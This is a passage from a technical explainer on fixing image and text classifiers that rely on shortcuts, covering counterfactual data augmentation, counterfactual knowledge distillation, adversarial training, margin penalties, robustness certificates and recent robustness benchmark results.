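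An earlier repair by the same researchers shows why influence is a risky measure of success. In their income model, people born in Mexico were the most likely to have a closest flip point with a different country of birth. The researchers computed new flip points with the country held at Mexico and added them to the training data with the original labels. After retraining, Mexico no longer appeared in the first ten principal components, and accuracy was almost unchanged. But 82% of the people involved had low incomes, so most of the added points represented Mexican-born people whose records had been improved as far as the decision boundary but were still labelled "low income". Training on these points could easily mean that people born in Mexico need even better records to be classified as high-income, and the principal components wouldn't necessarily show it.

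### Text edited by people

To stop a text classifier from relying on a shortcut, people can rewrite training examples so that the correct label changes and everything else stays the same. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edited review got the new label.

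A simple linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews classified 85.1% of original test reviews correctly but only 54.3% of edited ones, little better than guessing. When trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions instead, it classified 83.7% of the original test reviews and 87.3% of the edited ones correctly. The same change in training data raised the accuracy of BERT, a much stronger model, from 86.1% to 95.1% on edited reviews and lowered it by 1.7 points on originals.

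The edited test reviews came from the same pool of workers as the edited training reviews, so the models could have learned the workers' editing habits. BERT could tell original from edited reviews 77% of the time. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and training with edits improved accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

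As in contrast sets, the words that people leave unchanged appear equally often with both labels, so they don't predict either one. For example, the linear classifier had treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review, but workers had no reason to remove the word when they made a review positive, so it now appears in both the negative and positive versions.

### How incomplete edits make a model ignore useful features

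The same cancellation affects words that do matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference, the task that MNLI tests. The first text describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. The word "two" now appears once with each label, just like "horror". A model trained on many such pairs can learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number, so it may miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

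Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that if the edits cover too few of the features that determine the label, training on them can be worse than training without any edits. They then tested this with RoBERTa on 1,400 text pairs at a time. Each row of the table is a different training set, and the columns show accuracy (in percent) on different kinds of edit:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
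|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Only replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Only inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Only replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on examples with inserted words helped the classifier handle inserted words but lowered its accuracy on negation by 14 points. Accuracy on MNLI's more varied text pairs rose when the training data covered more kinds of edit with the same number of examples.

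In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman had already found that the edits bring no advantage over ordinary examples on this task. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues (1,700 originals and their edited versions) and, for comparison, on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained on the edited set did no better on MNLI. It did do better than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but no more than the same number of new examples. An edited sentence repeats most of the original, and the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one. Since writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, they saw no obvious reason to collect edits as training data.

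Edits can strengthen a shortcut. People often create a contradiction by adding "not" or "no", and Joshi and He found that negation words were more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited data than in the original data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs.

These results are consistent with the gains on film reviews. A reviewer usually expresses an opinion in many places, so a worker who reverses it has to change many different words. In a pair of short sentences, changing one word is often enough to change the label. In Joshi and He's tests on text pairs, edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and they helped BERT slightly but not the stronger RoBERTa.

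### Edits written by language models

Language models make edits easy to produce, so developers can use a much wider variety. Even before the current models, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that larger, more varied machine edits could work better than minimal human edits for training sentiment classifiers, but only in some settings.

Recent results are mixed. *Macro* (2026) trained the open model Gemma3-12B on two multilingual datasets, with and without edits the model had written. Edits from a direct prompt lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. Only edits from the paper's own method, which trains the model to write better ones, helped on both datasets. The researchers kept an edit only if the model's prediction was the intended new label. This guarantees that the edit flips the prediction, but not that the new label is correct, so the training data can include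 false counterfactuals.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports the same split between tasks for machine edits as for human edits. Training on machine edits generally made models more accurate on human-edited examples from SIB200, a topic classification dataset. On natural language inference, it made them less accurate in English, although training on edits in several languages improved accuracy in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

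A prompt can be written to target a known shortcut. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a language model edits only the first text of each pair. The second text then appears with different labels, so words like "sad", which often occur in neutral pairs, no longer predict the label. Removing this correlation is harmless here, because the second text alone shouldn't determine the label. The edits to the first text still need to vary, or the classifier may learn to detect only the kinds of change that the prompt tends to produce.

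There is less evidence about using such edits to train large language models. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that this has received limited attention, and most of the experiments above used much smaller classifiers. Stronger models may need the edits less, as RoBERTa did, so a developer should first check whether the same number of ordinary new examples would work as well.

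## Retraining image classifiers on judged counterfactuals

An image explainer such as SCE can produce a thousand edited photographs overnight, but it can't label them. When an edit flips a hair-colour classifier from "blond" to "not blond", the new photograph may show darker hair, which changes the correct label, or the same hair on a different face, which doesn't. Someone has to separate the true counterfactuals from the false ones before the images can be used for training.

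Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses judgments of counterfactuals to repair a classifier. "Distillation" means passing knowledge from a teacher to a student. Here the student is the faulty classifier, and the teacher is the person or program that judges the counterfactuals. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.) In 2025, Bender and colleagues extended CFKD with the SCE explainer and tested it on five datasets.

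### One round of the method

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which few men are blond. A classifier that learns to recognise blond hair from it can score well by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair. Suppose this student correctly classifies a photograph of a blond woman. One round of CFKD then goes as follows:

1. The explainer takes "not blond" as the target class and edits the photograph until the student predicts it. The woman now looks like a man, but the hair is still blond.
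2. The teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. It hasn't, so this is a false counterfactual.
3. The program adds the new picture to the training data with the original label, "blond".
4. After going through the whole dataset, the program retrains the student on the old and new images together.
5. The program measures how many of the retrained student's counterfactuals the teacher accepts, then starts the next round.

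The added picture shows a blond man labelled "blond", an example the training data lacked. The teacher only had to recognise blond hair, so nobody had to suspect beforehand that the model was confusing hair colour with sex.

If the explainer had darkened the woman's hair instead, the counterfactual would have been true. The 2025 paper contradicts itself on how to use true counterfactuals. Its text describes adding them to the training set with their new label, but its algorithm adds only false ones. The 2023 algorithm adds both kinds.

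The choice between the two rules probably matters little when the teacher is right, because the student already predicts the new label for a true counterfactual. But if the teacher wrongly accepts the blond man as a true counterfactual, the text's rule adds him to the training data as "not blond", which reinforces the shortcut. The algorithm's rule is safer because it leaves him out.

The best counterfactual for retraining changes the image more than is needed to flip the prediction. Bender and colleagues noted in 2023 that adding images right at the decision boundary to the training data hardly moves the boundary. They therefore let the explainer keep changing the image until the student gave the target class a confidence of 0.8. Going further makes a false counterfactual more informative, but also makes the image less and less related to the original.

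### Four teachers

The 2025 paper compares four teachers:

- **A person** looks at pairs of images on a screen and accepts or rejects each counterfactual.
- **An oracle** is a second network, trained on data without the shortcut. If its prediction for the edited image differs from the student's, the counterfactual is false.
- **A mask** marks where in the image the defining feature is. The program checks whether more of the change lies inside that region or outside it.
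- **A random teacher** decides by coin toss and serves as a control.

The comparison used the Square dataset from the earlier test of explainers, which consists of images of squares where the background is the shortcut. After one round, the person, the oracle and the mask had all improved the student, with the oracle improving it most. The random teacher reduced the student's performance to chance.

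Bender and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the judgments, not from having more images. In another experiment that supports this, they added random variations of the training images, generated by the same diffusion model. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on a smile dataset and 4 on Square, and didn't change on the other three datasets.

The collapse under the random teacher also hints that the program followed the rule in the text rather than the one in the algorithm. If it added every counterfactual, as in the text, and chose each label by coin toss, half of the new labels would be wrong. If it added only those judged false, as in the algorithm, the only wrong labels would be on true counterfactuals, which should be uncommon while the student relies on the background.

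The mask teacher needs an explainer that leaves the rest of the image alone, because the teacher adds up the changes inside the marked region and subtracts the changes outside it. Suppose the square covers 64 of an image's 4,096 pixels and brightens by 0.5, while the background drifts by a barely visible 0.01. The total is 64 × 0.5 − 4,032 × 0.01, or about −8, so the mask teacher rejects the counterfactual even though it changed the right feature.

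### What the oracle means for practice

The main results rely on the oracle, which most developers won't have. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the data needed to train it are not available in real applications, and that a developer who had them should train the classifier on them directly. The oracle makes large experiments easy to run and repeat, but it only simulates an expert.

The simulation may also overstate the benefit of CFKD, which improved students even when the training data contained no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues suggest that the oracle passed on knowledge of other, unknown shortcuts. That is plausible, but the oracle had also learned from an extended dataset, so it may simply have been a better classifier. A person who judges by a clear definition could do as well as the oracle, or could get tired and miss faint edits.

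In the 2025 paper, the human teacher worked only on Square, where anyone can see whether the small square changed. The result shows that the procedure works with a human teacher, but not how accurately a pathologist would judge edited tissue images or how many mistakes the retraining can tolerate.

The workload is manageable for easy tasks. At ten seconds per pair, judging 1,000 pairs takes a little under three hours per round. For a medical classifier, it makes sense to have two experts judge the same hundred pairs first. If they often disagree, the edits are probably too unclear to train on.

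CFKD should be most useful when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. It still worked in that setting because the explainer can create the missing combinations. Methods that give more weight to rare groups can't help there because those groups have no examples.

### When to stop

Validation images usually contain the shortcut too, so CFKD doesn't use ordinary validation accuracy to decide when the repair is finished. It uses feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

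feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all judged counterfactuals.

Suppose the teacher accepts 50 of 200 counterfactuals after the first round and 150 of 200 after the second. Feedback accuracy has risen from 25% to 75%, so the second student is the better choice. Feedback accuracy approaches 100% if the student learns to use the same features as the teacher.

Feedback accuracy depends on the explainer as well as the student. For example, DiME's successful flips on Square never changed the background, which the classifier relied on. If those flips had changed the square, a teacher would have accepted all of them, and a badly biased classifier would have had a feedback accuracy of 100%. A high feedback accuracy is therefore reassuring only if the explainer is already known to be able to expose the kind of shortcut in question.

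### The explainer decides how much the repair helps

Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with four explainers on three datasets. Besides Square, these were the faces with a copyright tag (Smiling) and the tissue images with the hospital as a shortcut (Camelyon17). They used 1,000 images from each dataset and made the shortcut so strong that about 98% of the images fit it. The table shows average group accuracy in percent, before the repair and after it with each explainer:

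| Dataset | Before repair | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

Only SCE helped on all three datasets. ACE matched it on Smiling, where the shortcut is a small tag, but had no effect on the other two, where the shortcut covers the whole image. This fits ACE's tendency to make small edits. On Square, ACE had also flipped only 3.4% of predictions in the earlier comparison, which left almost no counterfactuals to judge.

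Some of these differences may come from chance. A follow-up paper, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), repeated the Square experiment four times for each explainer. It reports "gain", the share of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100% that the repair closes. SCE still led, with a gain of 91%, but DiME, which had achieved nothing in 2025, had a gain of 69%. ACE averaged 39% with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which is what two complete failures and two gains of 78% would produce. A developer should run the repair several times before deciding whether an explainer works.

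With SCE and strong shortcuts, CFKD's smallest gain was on the blond-hair task, where average group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. Delzer and Bender later found CFKD the most consistently effective of the repair methods they compared, although Bender had helped invent it.

The repair still improved results when the classifier started from a larger pretrained model. UNI is a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tissue images. On Camelyon17, the repair raised a simple classifier on top of UNI from 70.6% to 75.2%. The small network trained from scratch started at 55.3% and ended higher, at 78.7%.

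### Counting follicles in rat ovaries

The idea for CFKD came from a neural network classifier that an industrial partner had trained to count follicles, the structures in which egg cells mature, because counting them by hand is slow. Toxicologists use these counts to test whether a chemical harms fertility, comparing the ovaries of rats whose mothers were exposed to it with those of rats whose mothers weren't. They distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, from growing ones, which have more.

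The network was accurate on test images, but heatmaps of the pixels it relied on did not show the expected attention to cell layers or reveal what it used instead. Counterfactuals revealed that it used follicle size, because the explainer made a primordial follicle bigger to turn it into a growing one.

Growing follicles usually are bigger, but size doesn't define them. The dataset from the 2025 paper contains 1,507 images:

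| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Primordial** | 776 | 155 |
| **Growing** | 117 | 459 |

A rule that uses only size classifies 1,235 of these images correctly, or 82%. Its average group accuracy is 50%, because it misclassifies every small growing follicle and every large primordial one. In a toxicity test, if a chemical made growing follicles smaller without stopping their development, the rule would count them as primordial, and the test would misidentify the chemical's effect.

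CFKD raised the average group accuracy of the follicle classifier from 65.9% to 83.9%. In the examples that Bender and colleagues show, the counterfactuals changed as well. Before retraining, the explainer changed the size of the follicle, and afterwards it changed the inner granulosa cells. The other datasets show the same shift:

| Dataset | Edit before retraining | Edit after retraining |
|---|---|---|
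| Square | Background | Small square |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | Facial expression |
| Blond hair | Make-up | Hair colour |
| Follicles | Size | Inner granulosa cells |

These are selected pictures, so they illustrate the change but don't measure how common it is. An accuracy of 83.9% also means an average error rate of 16% across the four groups, which is high for a count that is supposed to detect harm.

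### Judging a direction instead of each image

The 2023 paper already included a way to reduce the teacher's work. A program arranged the counterfactuals on a map so that similar changes lay close together, and an expert drew boxes around the clusters where the wrong feature had changed. This works only if the map separates the changes properly.

The 2026 follow-up extends this with an explainer called DiDAE. A foundation model converts each photograph into several hundred numbers, which give its position in a space. DiDAE uses a fixed set of directions in that space, such as one for blond hair and one for a masculine appearance. It moves the photograph's position along one direction until it reaches the most extreme value among the validation images, then generates an image from the new position.

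Since every edit along a direction is meant to change the same thing, a teacher can judge the whole direction from one page of before-and-after pairs. With three classifiers, ten directions and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, a teacher who judges directions instead of individual counterfactuals makes ten decisions rather than 3,000.

On Square, judging each direction only once did not reduce the gain, which was 80.1%, compared with 79.2% when an oracle judged every image. On the blond-hair task, it reduced the gain from 32.7% to 20.9%. The directions there were less cleanly separated, and one judgment accepts or rejects all the images along a direction, including those in which something else changed.

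DiDAE is also much faster than SCE because it doesn't follow a gradient through the diffusion model. On Square, it made 47.8 counterfactuals per second on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.02 for SCE. At those speeds, 1,000 counterfactuals take about 21 seconds with DiDAE and 14 hours with SCE. On Camelyon17, DiDAE was only about 17 times as fast. Both explainers also need an image generator, which is trained separately and only once.

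DiDAE's faster counterfactuals did not always repair the classifier better than SCE's. On Square, DiDAE's average gain was 77%, below SCE's 91%. Its average gain was higher than that of a single SCE run on blond hair (35.5% compared with 23.4%) and Camelyon17 (35% compared with 22.2%), but its Camelyon17 results varied by about 10 points between runs.

For the blond-hair task, the researchers had fitted DiDAE's directions to photographs labelled for hair colour and sex. The shortcut had therefore already been labelled, which removes one of CFKD's main advantages. A second experiment is closer to a real search for shortcuts. It ranked a public set of 6,144 directions by how often an edit along each one flipped the prediction of a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars.

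One of the top directions led to a view along railway tracks, a shortcut that the researchers had not seen reported before. The paper's first author judged the directions, so the teacher in this experiment on real photographs was a person. One round of retraining raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This 0.8-point gain is very small. The original classifier had misclassified only one of the 28 freight cars with tracks, and classifying that photograph correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points.

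A test with a planted shortcut gave stronger evidence. The researchers filtered the training data so that fireboats always had a water jet and lifeboats never did. The jet came first in the ranking, and retraining raised accuracy on images without a jet from 93.4% to 98.1%.

The ranking counts a flip only if the real classifier changes its prediction for the finished image and a second check confirms that the intended feature changed. For example, a direction labelled "hertfordshire" seemed to flip 309 predictions before DiDAE generated the images, but only four of those flips passed both checks.

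### When one class has few examples

*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) applies CFKD to datasets in which one class is rare. Hackstein and Bender argue that a classifier is more likely to learn shortcuts when a class has few examples. Suppose an irrelevant feature is present in half of all images. The probability that it is present in all n examples of the rare class, or absent from all of them, is 2¹⁻ⁿ. This is about 6% for five examples and 0.2% for ten. If images have 1,000 such features, about two of them will be present in all ten examples or absent from all ten by chance.

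The experiments used 100 or 200 images of the rare class. That is far too many for a perfect match of this kind, but weaker chance correlations can still mislead a classifier. An oracle labelled 1,000 SCE counterfactuals for each classifier, and the program added all of them, true and false, to the training data. The table shows F1 scores in percent when the other class had 30 times as many images. The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of target images it detects.

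| Task | 100 rare images, before | 100 rare images, after | 200 rare images, before | 200 rare images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 81.3 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Male | 82.2 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 90.2 |
| Cancer | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

CFKD clearly helped with 100 rare images but helped very little with 200. Doubling the real data had about the same effect as CFKD. On the cancer images, both gave a score of 91.5%, although doubling the data also doubled the common class. If a hospital can collect another hundred images of a rare condition, that may be cheaper than running SCE and paying an expert to judge 1,000 edited images, while CFKD makes more sense when no further cases exist.

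### Leaving out the teacher

In *Did Models Sufficient Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) make counterfactuals by removing parts of an image, without using a teacher. Their method, SS-CA, divides a photograph into regions and looks for a small set whose removal flips the prediction to the closest competing class. If removing a few regions changes the prediction from "robin" to "heron", SS-CA fills the gaps with background from another picture and keeps the label "robin". It then trains the classifier on both the original and the edited image, so the classifier has to learn to recognise the robin from what is left.

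The search adds one region at a time. Each step tests every remaining region twice, once by removing it along with the regions already chosen and once by showing only it and those regions. With 50 regions and ten steps, that is 910 passes through the classifier per image. A later version of the method limits the computation by running the search only at certain points during training.

The gains were small but consistent. With the image model CLIP, accuracy rose from 89.50% to 91.14% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and from 60.94% to 62.59% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the gain was 0.63 percentage points. The choice of regions mattered, because a cruder counterfactual method based on gradients lowered accuracy on the 100 classes to 89.14%.

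Keeping the original label is safe only if the object is still recognisable, and without a teacher nothing checks this. Suppose a classifier correctly relies on a swan's neck and body, and SS-CA replaces both with background. Training on the resulting picture of a lake labelled "swan" would teach the classifier to associate lakes with swans, a shortcut it had avoided. The later version fills the removed regions with blurred or averaged versions of themselves instead of outside backgrounds, which can distort what the image shows. These edits are milder, but a person would still have to check a sample to find out how often the label is wrong.

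## Retraining against worst-case perturbations

A teacher who judges counterfactuals can help when a classifier relies on the wrong feature. But sometimes tiny changes flip correct predictions and share no pattern that a person could name. In that case the classifier's margins are too small, and the usual fix is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on versions of its training examples altered by the most harmful small changes.

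### A search before every update

The developer first chooses a radius ε, the largest change the classifier should withstand. The training problem is then

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ), with each xᵢ′ within ε of xᵢ.

Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier f, yᵢ is the correct label of example xᵢ, and the loss L is high when the model gives that label a low probability. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe the usual way to solve it. On CIFAR-10, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255, they let every value change by up to 8:

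1. For each colour value in an image, find out whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
2. Move every value by 2 in the harmful direction, but never more than 8 from where it started or outside the valid range.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there have been ten moves.
4. Update the weights using the changed images and their original labels.
5. Take the next batch of images and search again with the new weights.

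Each update needs about eleven forward-backward passes through the network instead of one. Many recent versions also include the unchanged images in the loss to reduce the drop in accuracy on them.

Suppose the loan model with score 3x + 4y − 20 correctly refuses an applicant at (2, 3), who scores −2. If each feature may change by up to 1, the worst change moves the applicant to (3, 4), which scores 5. Adversarial training adds (3, 4) to the training data with the label "refuse", which pushes the boundary away from the applicant.

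Each update moves the boundary, so a developer who saves computation by finding every flip point once and adding them all to the training data can miss closer ones that only a new search would find. For example, the closest flip point to the applicant at (0, 0) is (2.4, 3.2). Suppose that after training on this point with the label "refuse", the model approves everyone whose x is above 3. It now correctly refuses (2.4, 3.2), but the applicant's closest flip point is now (3, 0), so the margin has shrunk from 4 to 3.

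Adversarial training also depends on how well the search finds the worst change. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares methods that save time by taking a single large step, and measures robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. With a radius of 12 colour levels, the simplest one-step method produced a classifier that correctly labelled 80.2% of unchanged images and 0.0% of attacked ones. The paper's own one-step method scored 71.1% on unchanged images and 32.1% on attacked ones. Even ten steps may miss the worst change, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness.

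### Enlarging margins, and the problem of one radius

Other methods put the margin into the loss directly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review methods for networks with a known limit L on steepness, meaning that the scores, taken together as a vector, never move by more than L for each unit of change in the input. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) Let M be the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. One common penalty is

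max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

The √2 is there because one score can rise while the other falls. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the required gap is about 0.71. An image with a gap of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.41, and an image with a gap of 2 gets none. Another method adds an extra class that gets the highest score whenever the gap is too small, so that ordinary training teaches the model to avoid predicting that class.

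All of these methods need a value for ε, and one value rarely suits every example. In the ships-and-planes network, one image was more than ten times as far from the boundary as another. If the loan data also contained an applicant at (3, 4) who should be approved, a radius of 1 per feature would put (3, 4) in the training data with both labels. The changed versions of the two applicants overlap unless the radius is below 0.5, but a radius that small requires little robustness for applicants far from the boundary. A radius that is too large can also train the model to ignore changes that matter, as in the digit classifier that kept its prediction after people had edited a 3 into a 5.

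Larger radii also reduce accuracy on unchanged images. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the accuracy of the paper's method fell from 89.0% to 71.1% as the radius rose from 2 to 12 colour levels. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained separate ImageNet classifiers for radii of 0.14 and 1, measured as straight-line distances with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Their largest model classified 57.0% of unchanged images correctly when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger one.

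Some methods adapt slightly to each example. One described by Brau and colleagues pushes less on images whose gap is already large enough, and another requires a large gap only from the class that is close. Both still start from a single ε. A developer could also cap each example's radius at half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, which guarantees that regions with different labels don't overlap. This would help with tabular data, but photographs of different classes are usually so far apart that the cap would rarely apply.

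### Where the boundary is close and what moves it

A single number for the margin doesn't show how much it varies with direction. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the margin separately in different directions, using a version of DeepFool that changed the input only in directions they chose.

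The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The trained network classified every test point correctly. Its median margin, the size of the smallest change that flipped a prediction, was 2.5 in the separating direction, 12.4 when the change could combine all 99 noise directions, and 102 when it could use only three random directions among those 99. The network's predictions therefore depended mainly on the useful direction and were barely affected by the others.

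Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful for classifying photographs, so the researchers split images into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. On ImageNet and handwritten digits, margins were small in the low frequencies and large in the high ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even, which suggests that the network also used fine detail.

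Two experiments indicate that the data cause this pattern. When networks were trained on ImageNet and digit images with the low and high frequencies swapped, the pattern of margins largely swapped too. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images filtered to remove high frequencies was almost insensitive to fine detail, yet its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3% lower. A network trained on the unfiltered images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly.

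Very few examples are enough to move the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 of its training images with versions that DeepFool had moved across the boundary, kept the original labels, and trained a little longer. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved a long way from those 100 images in the direction of the added change, but it moved much less near 1,000 images they hadn't altered. This supports adding flip points with their original labels to repair particular cases, but a developer who does so for 100 images shouldn't expect the other 49,900 to become robust.

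Moving training points slightly can make a network switch features. In another artificial dataset, the classes differed slightly in one feature and followed a complicated alternating pattern in a second. When the value separating the classes in the first feature was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the first feature, and its boundary became straight.

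Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that adversarial training works through this sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, the harmful changes found during training were almost entirely in the low frequencies, but the margins grew most in the high frequencies. The network had stopped using fine detail that it would otherwise have relied on. So adversarial training changes which features the network uses, as well as pushing the boundary back, and this matters for both the network's accuracy and its shortcuts.

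### Upper and lower bounds

A flip found by an attack or a solver gives only an upper bound on the margin. A certificate gives a proven lower bound, so no change smaller than that bound can flip the prediction. For two classes and a single score, the lower bound is the score's distance from the threshold divided by an upper bound on how fast the score can change with the input.

The refused applicant at (0, 0) scores −20. Suppose an analyst knows only that the score can't change by more than 8 per unit of distance. The score must rise by 20 to reach zero, so flipping the prediction takes a change of at least 20/8 = 2.5 units. The bisection search described earlier found a flip at 4.11, so the margin is between 2.5 and 4.11, and the analyst can't yet tell whether a change of 3 could flip the decision. The true steepness is 5, which would give a certificate of 20/5 = 4. This equals the margin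 because a linear score is equally steep everywhere.

Multiplying the steepness limits of a neural network's layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. If 20 layers can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the limit is about 3,300. Designers of certifiable networks therefore build or train every layer to stretch changes by a factor of at most 1. Computing the certificate then takes one pass through the network, while an exact search may take hours.

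Brau and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 image to show that a large score gap alone does not prove that a prediction is robust. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on this image, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to close it. A different network with limited steepness had a certificate guaranteeing that no change smaller than about 0.24 would flip its prediction. The second network is therefore more stable on this image, because its lower bound is higher than the first network's upper bound.

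Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound too, because a stronger attack may find more flips. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and reports 78.21% accuracy under a 50-step attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the same model under AutoAttack.

Errors in the program that computes certificates can also make them wrong. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in one program that let a model appear certified on 98.42% of digit test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Underestimating the steepness, which is the divisor in the calculation, also makes a certificate too large. Even a correct certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction may still be wrong.

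### Results in 2025 and 2026

The most common benchmark uses CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8 colour levels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinary classifiers to less than 10% accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues came close to the leaderboard's best robust accuracy with a large transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller transformer.

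| Classifier | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust leaderboard model, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Large vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Smaller vision transformer, 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Much of the recent progress comes from synthetic training images made by diffusion models. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, accuracy under a simpler attack rose from 56.9% with only real training images to 73.8% when 90% were synthetic. Huang and colleagues also trained their classifier to imitate a diffusion model's internal features. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 points for one ImageNet classifier, and also improved accuracy on unchanged images.

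More data and computation may not be enough to make classifiers robust. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that raising robust accuracy on this benchmark from 74% to a ceiling of about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is almost a billion times as many as the 74% model took, which was a little over 10²¹.

Certified results apply to much smaller changes, though they look similar. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' best model classified 92.7% of unchanged images correctly. It was both correct and certified on 81.7% of images for changes up to a straight-line distance of 0.14, and on 55.8% for changes up to 0.42. Changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 8 levels moves it a distance of 1.74, about 12 times the smaller certified distance.

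Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unchanged images, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Among robust models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary model with the same architecture, accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on the harder CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older models, and the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so a developer starting now might lose less accuracy.

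Whether the loss of accuracy is justified depends on who might alter the inputs. People try to fool spam filters every day, but they probably don't do the same to a hospital's tissue classifier. There, an extra error in every 12 or 13 images would be a lot to accept for protection against an unlikely attack.

### Are the counterfactuals of robust models more readable?

If a robust model withstands all changes of up to 8 colour levels, flipping its prediction takes a larger change, which is easier to see. The changes that adversarial training finds on CIFAR-10 are mostly low-frequency, so they affect broad areas of light and colour instead of resembling static. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained models have more readable gradients.

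Huang and colleagues found further evidence in networks' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct that activity from a few active features out of a long list. Reconstruction worked better for adversarially trained ImageNet models that also used synthetic images, and better still for those that also imitated a diffusion model's features. Earlier work they cite found that adversarial training itself has this effect, and that larger perturbation radii strengthen it. If a network's features are easier to separate, a change that flips its prediction may be easier to describe.

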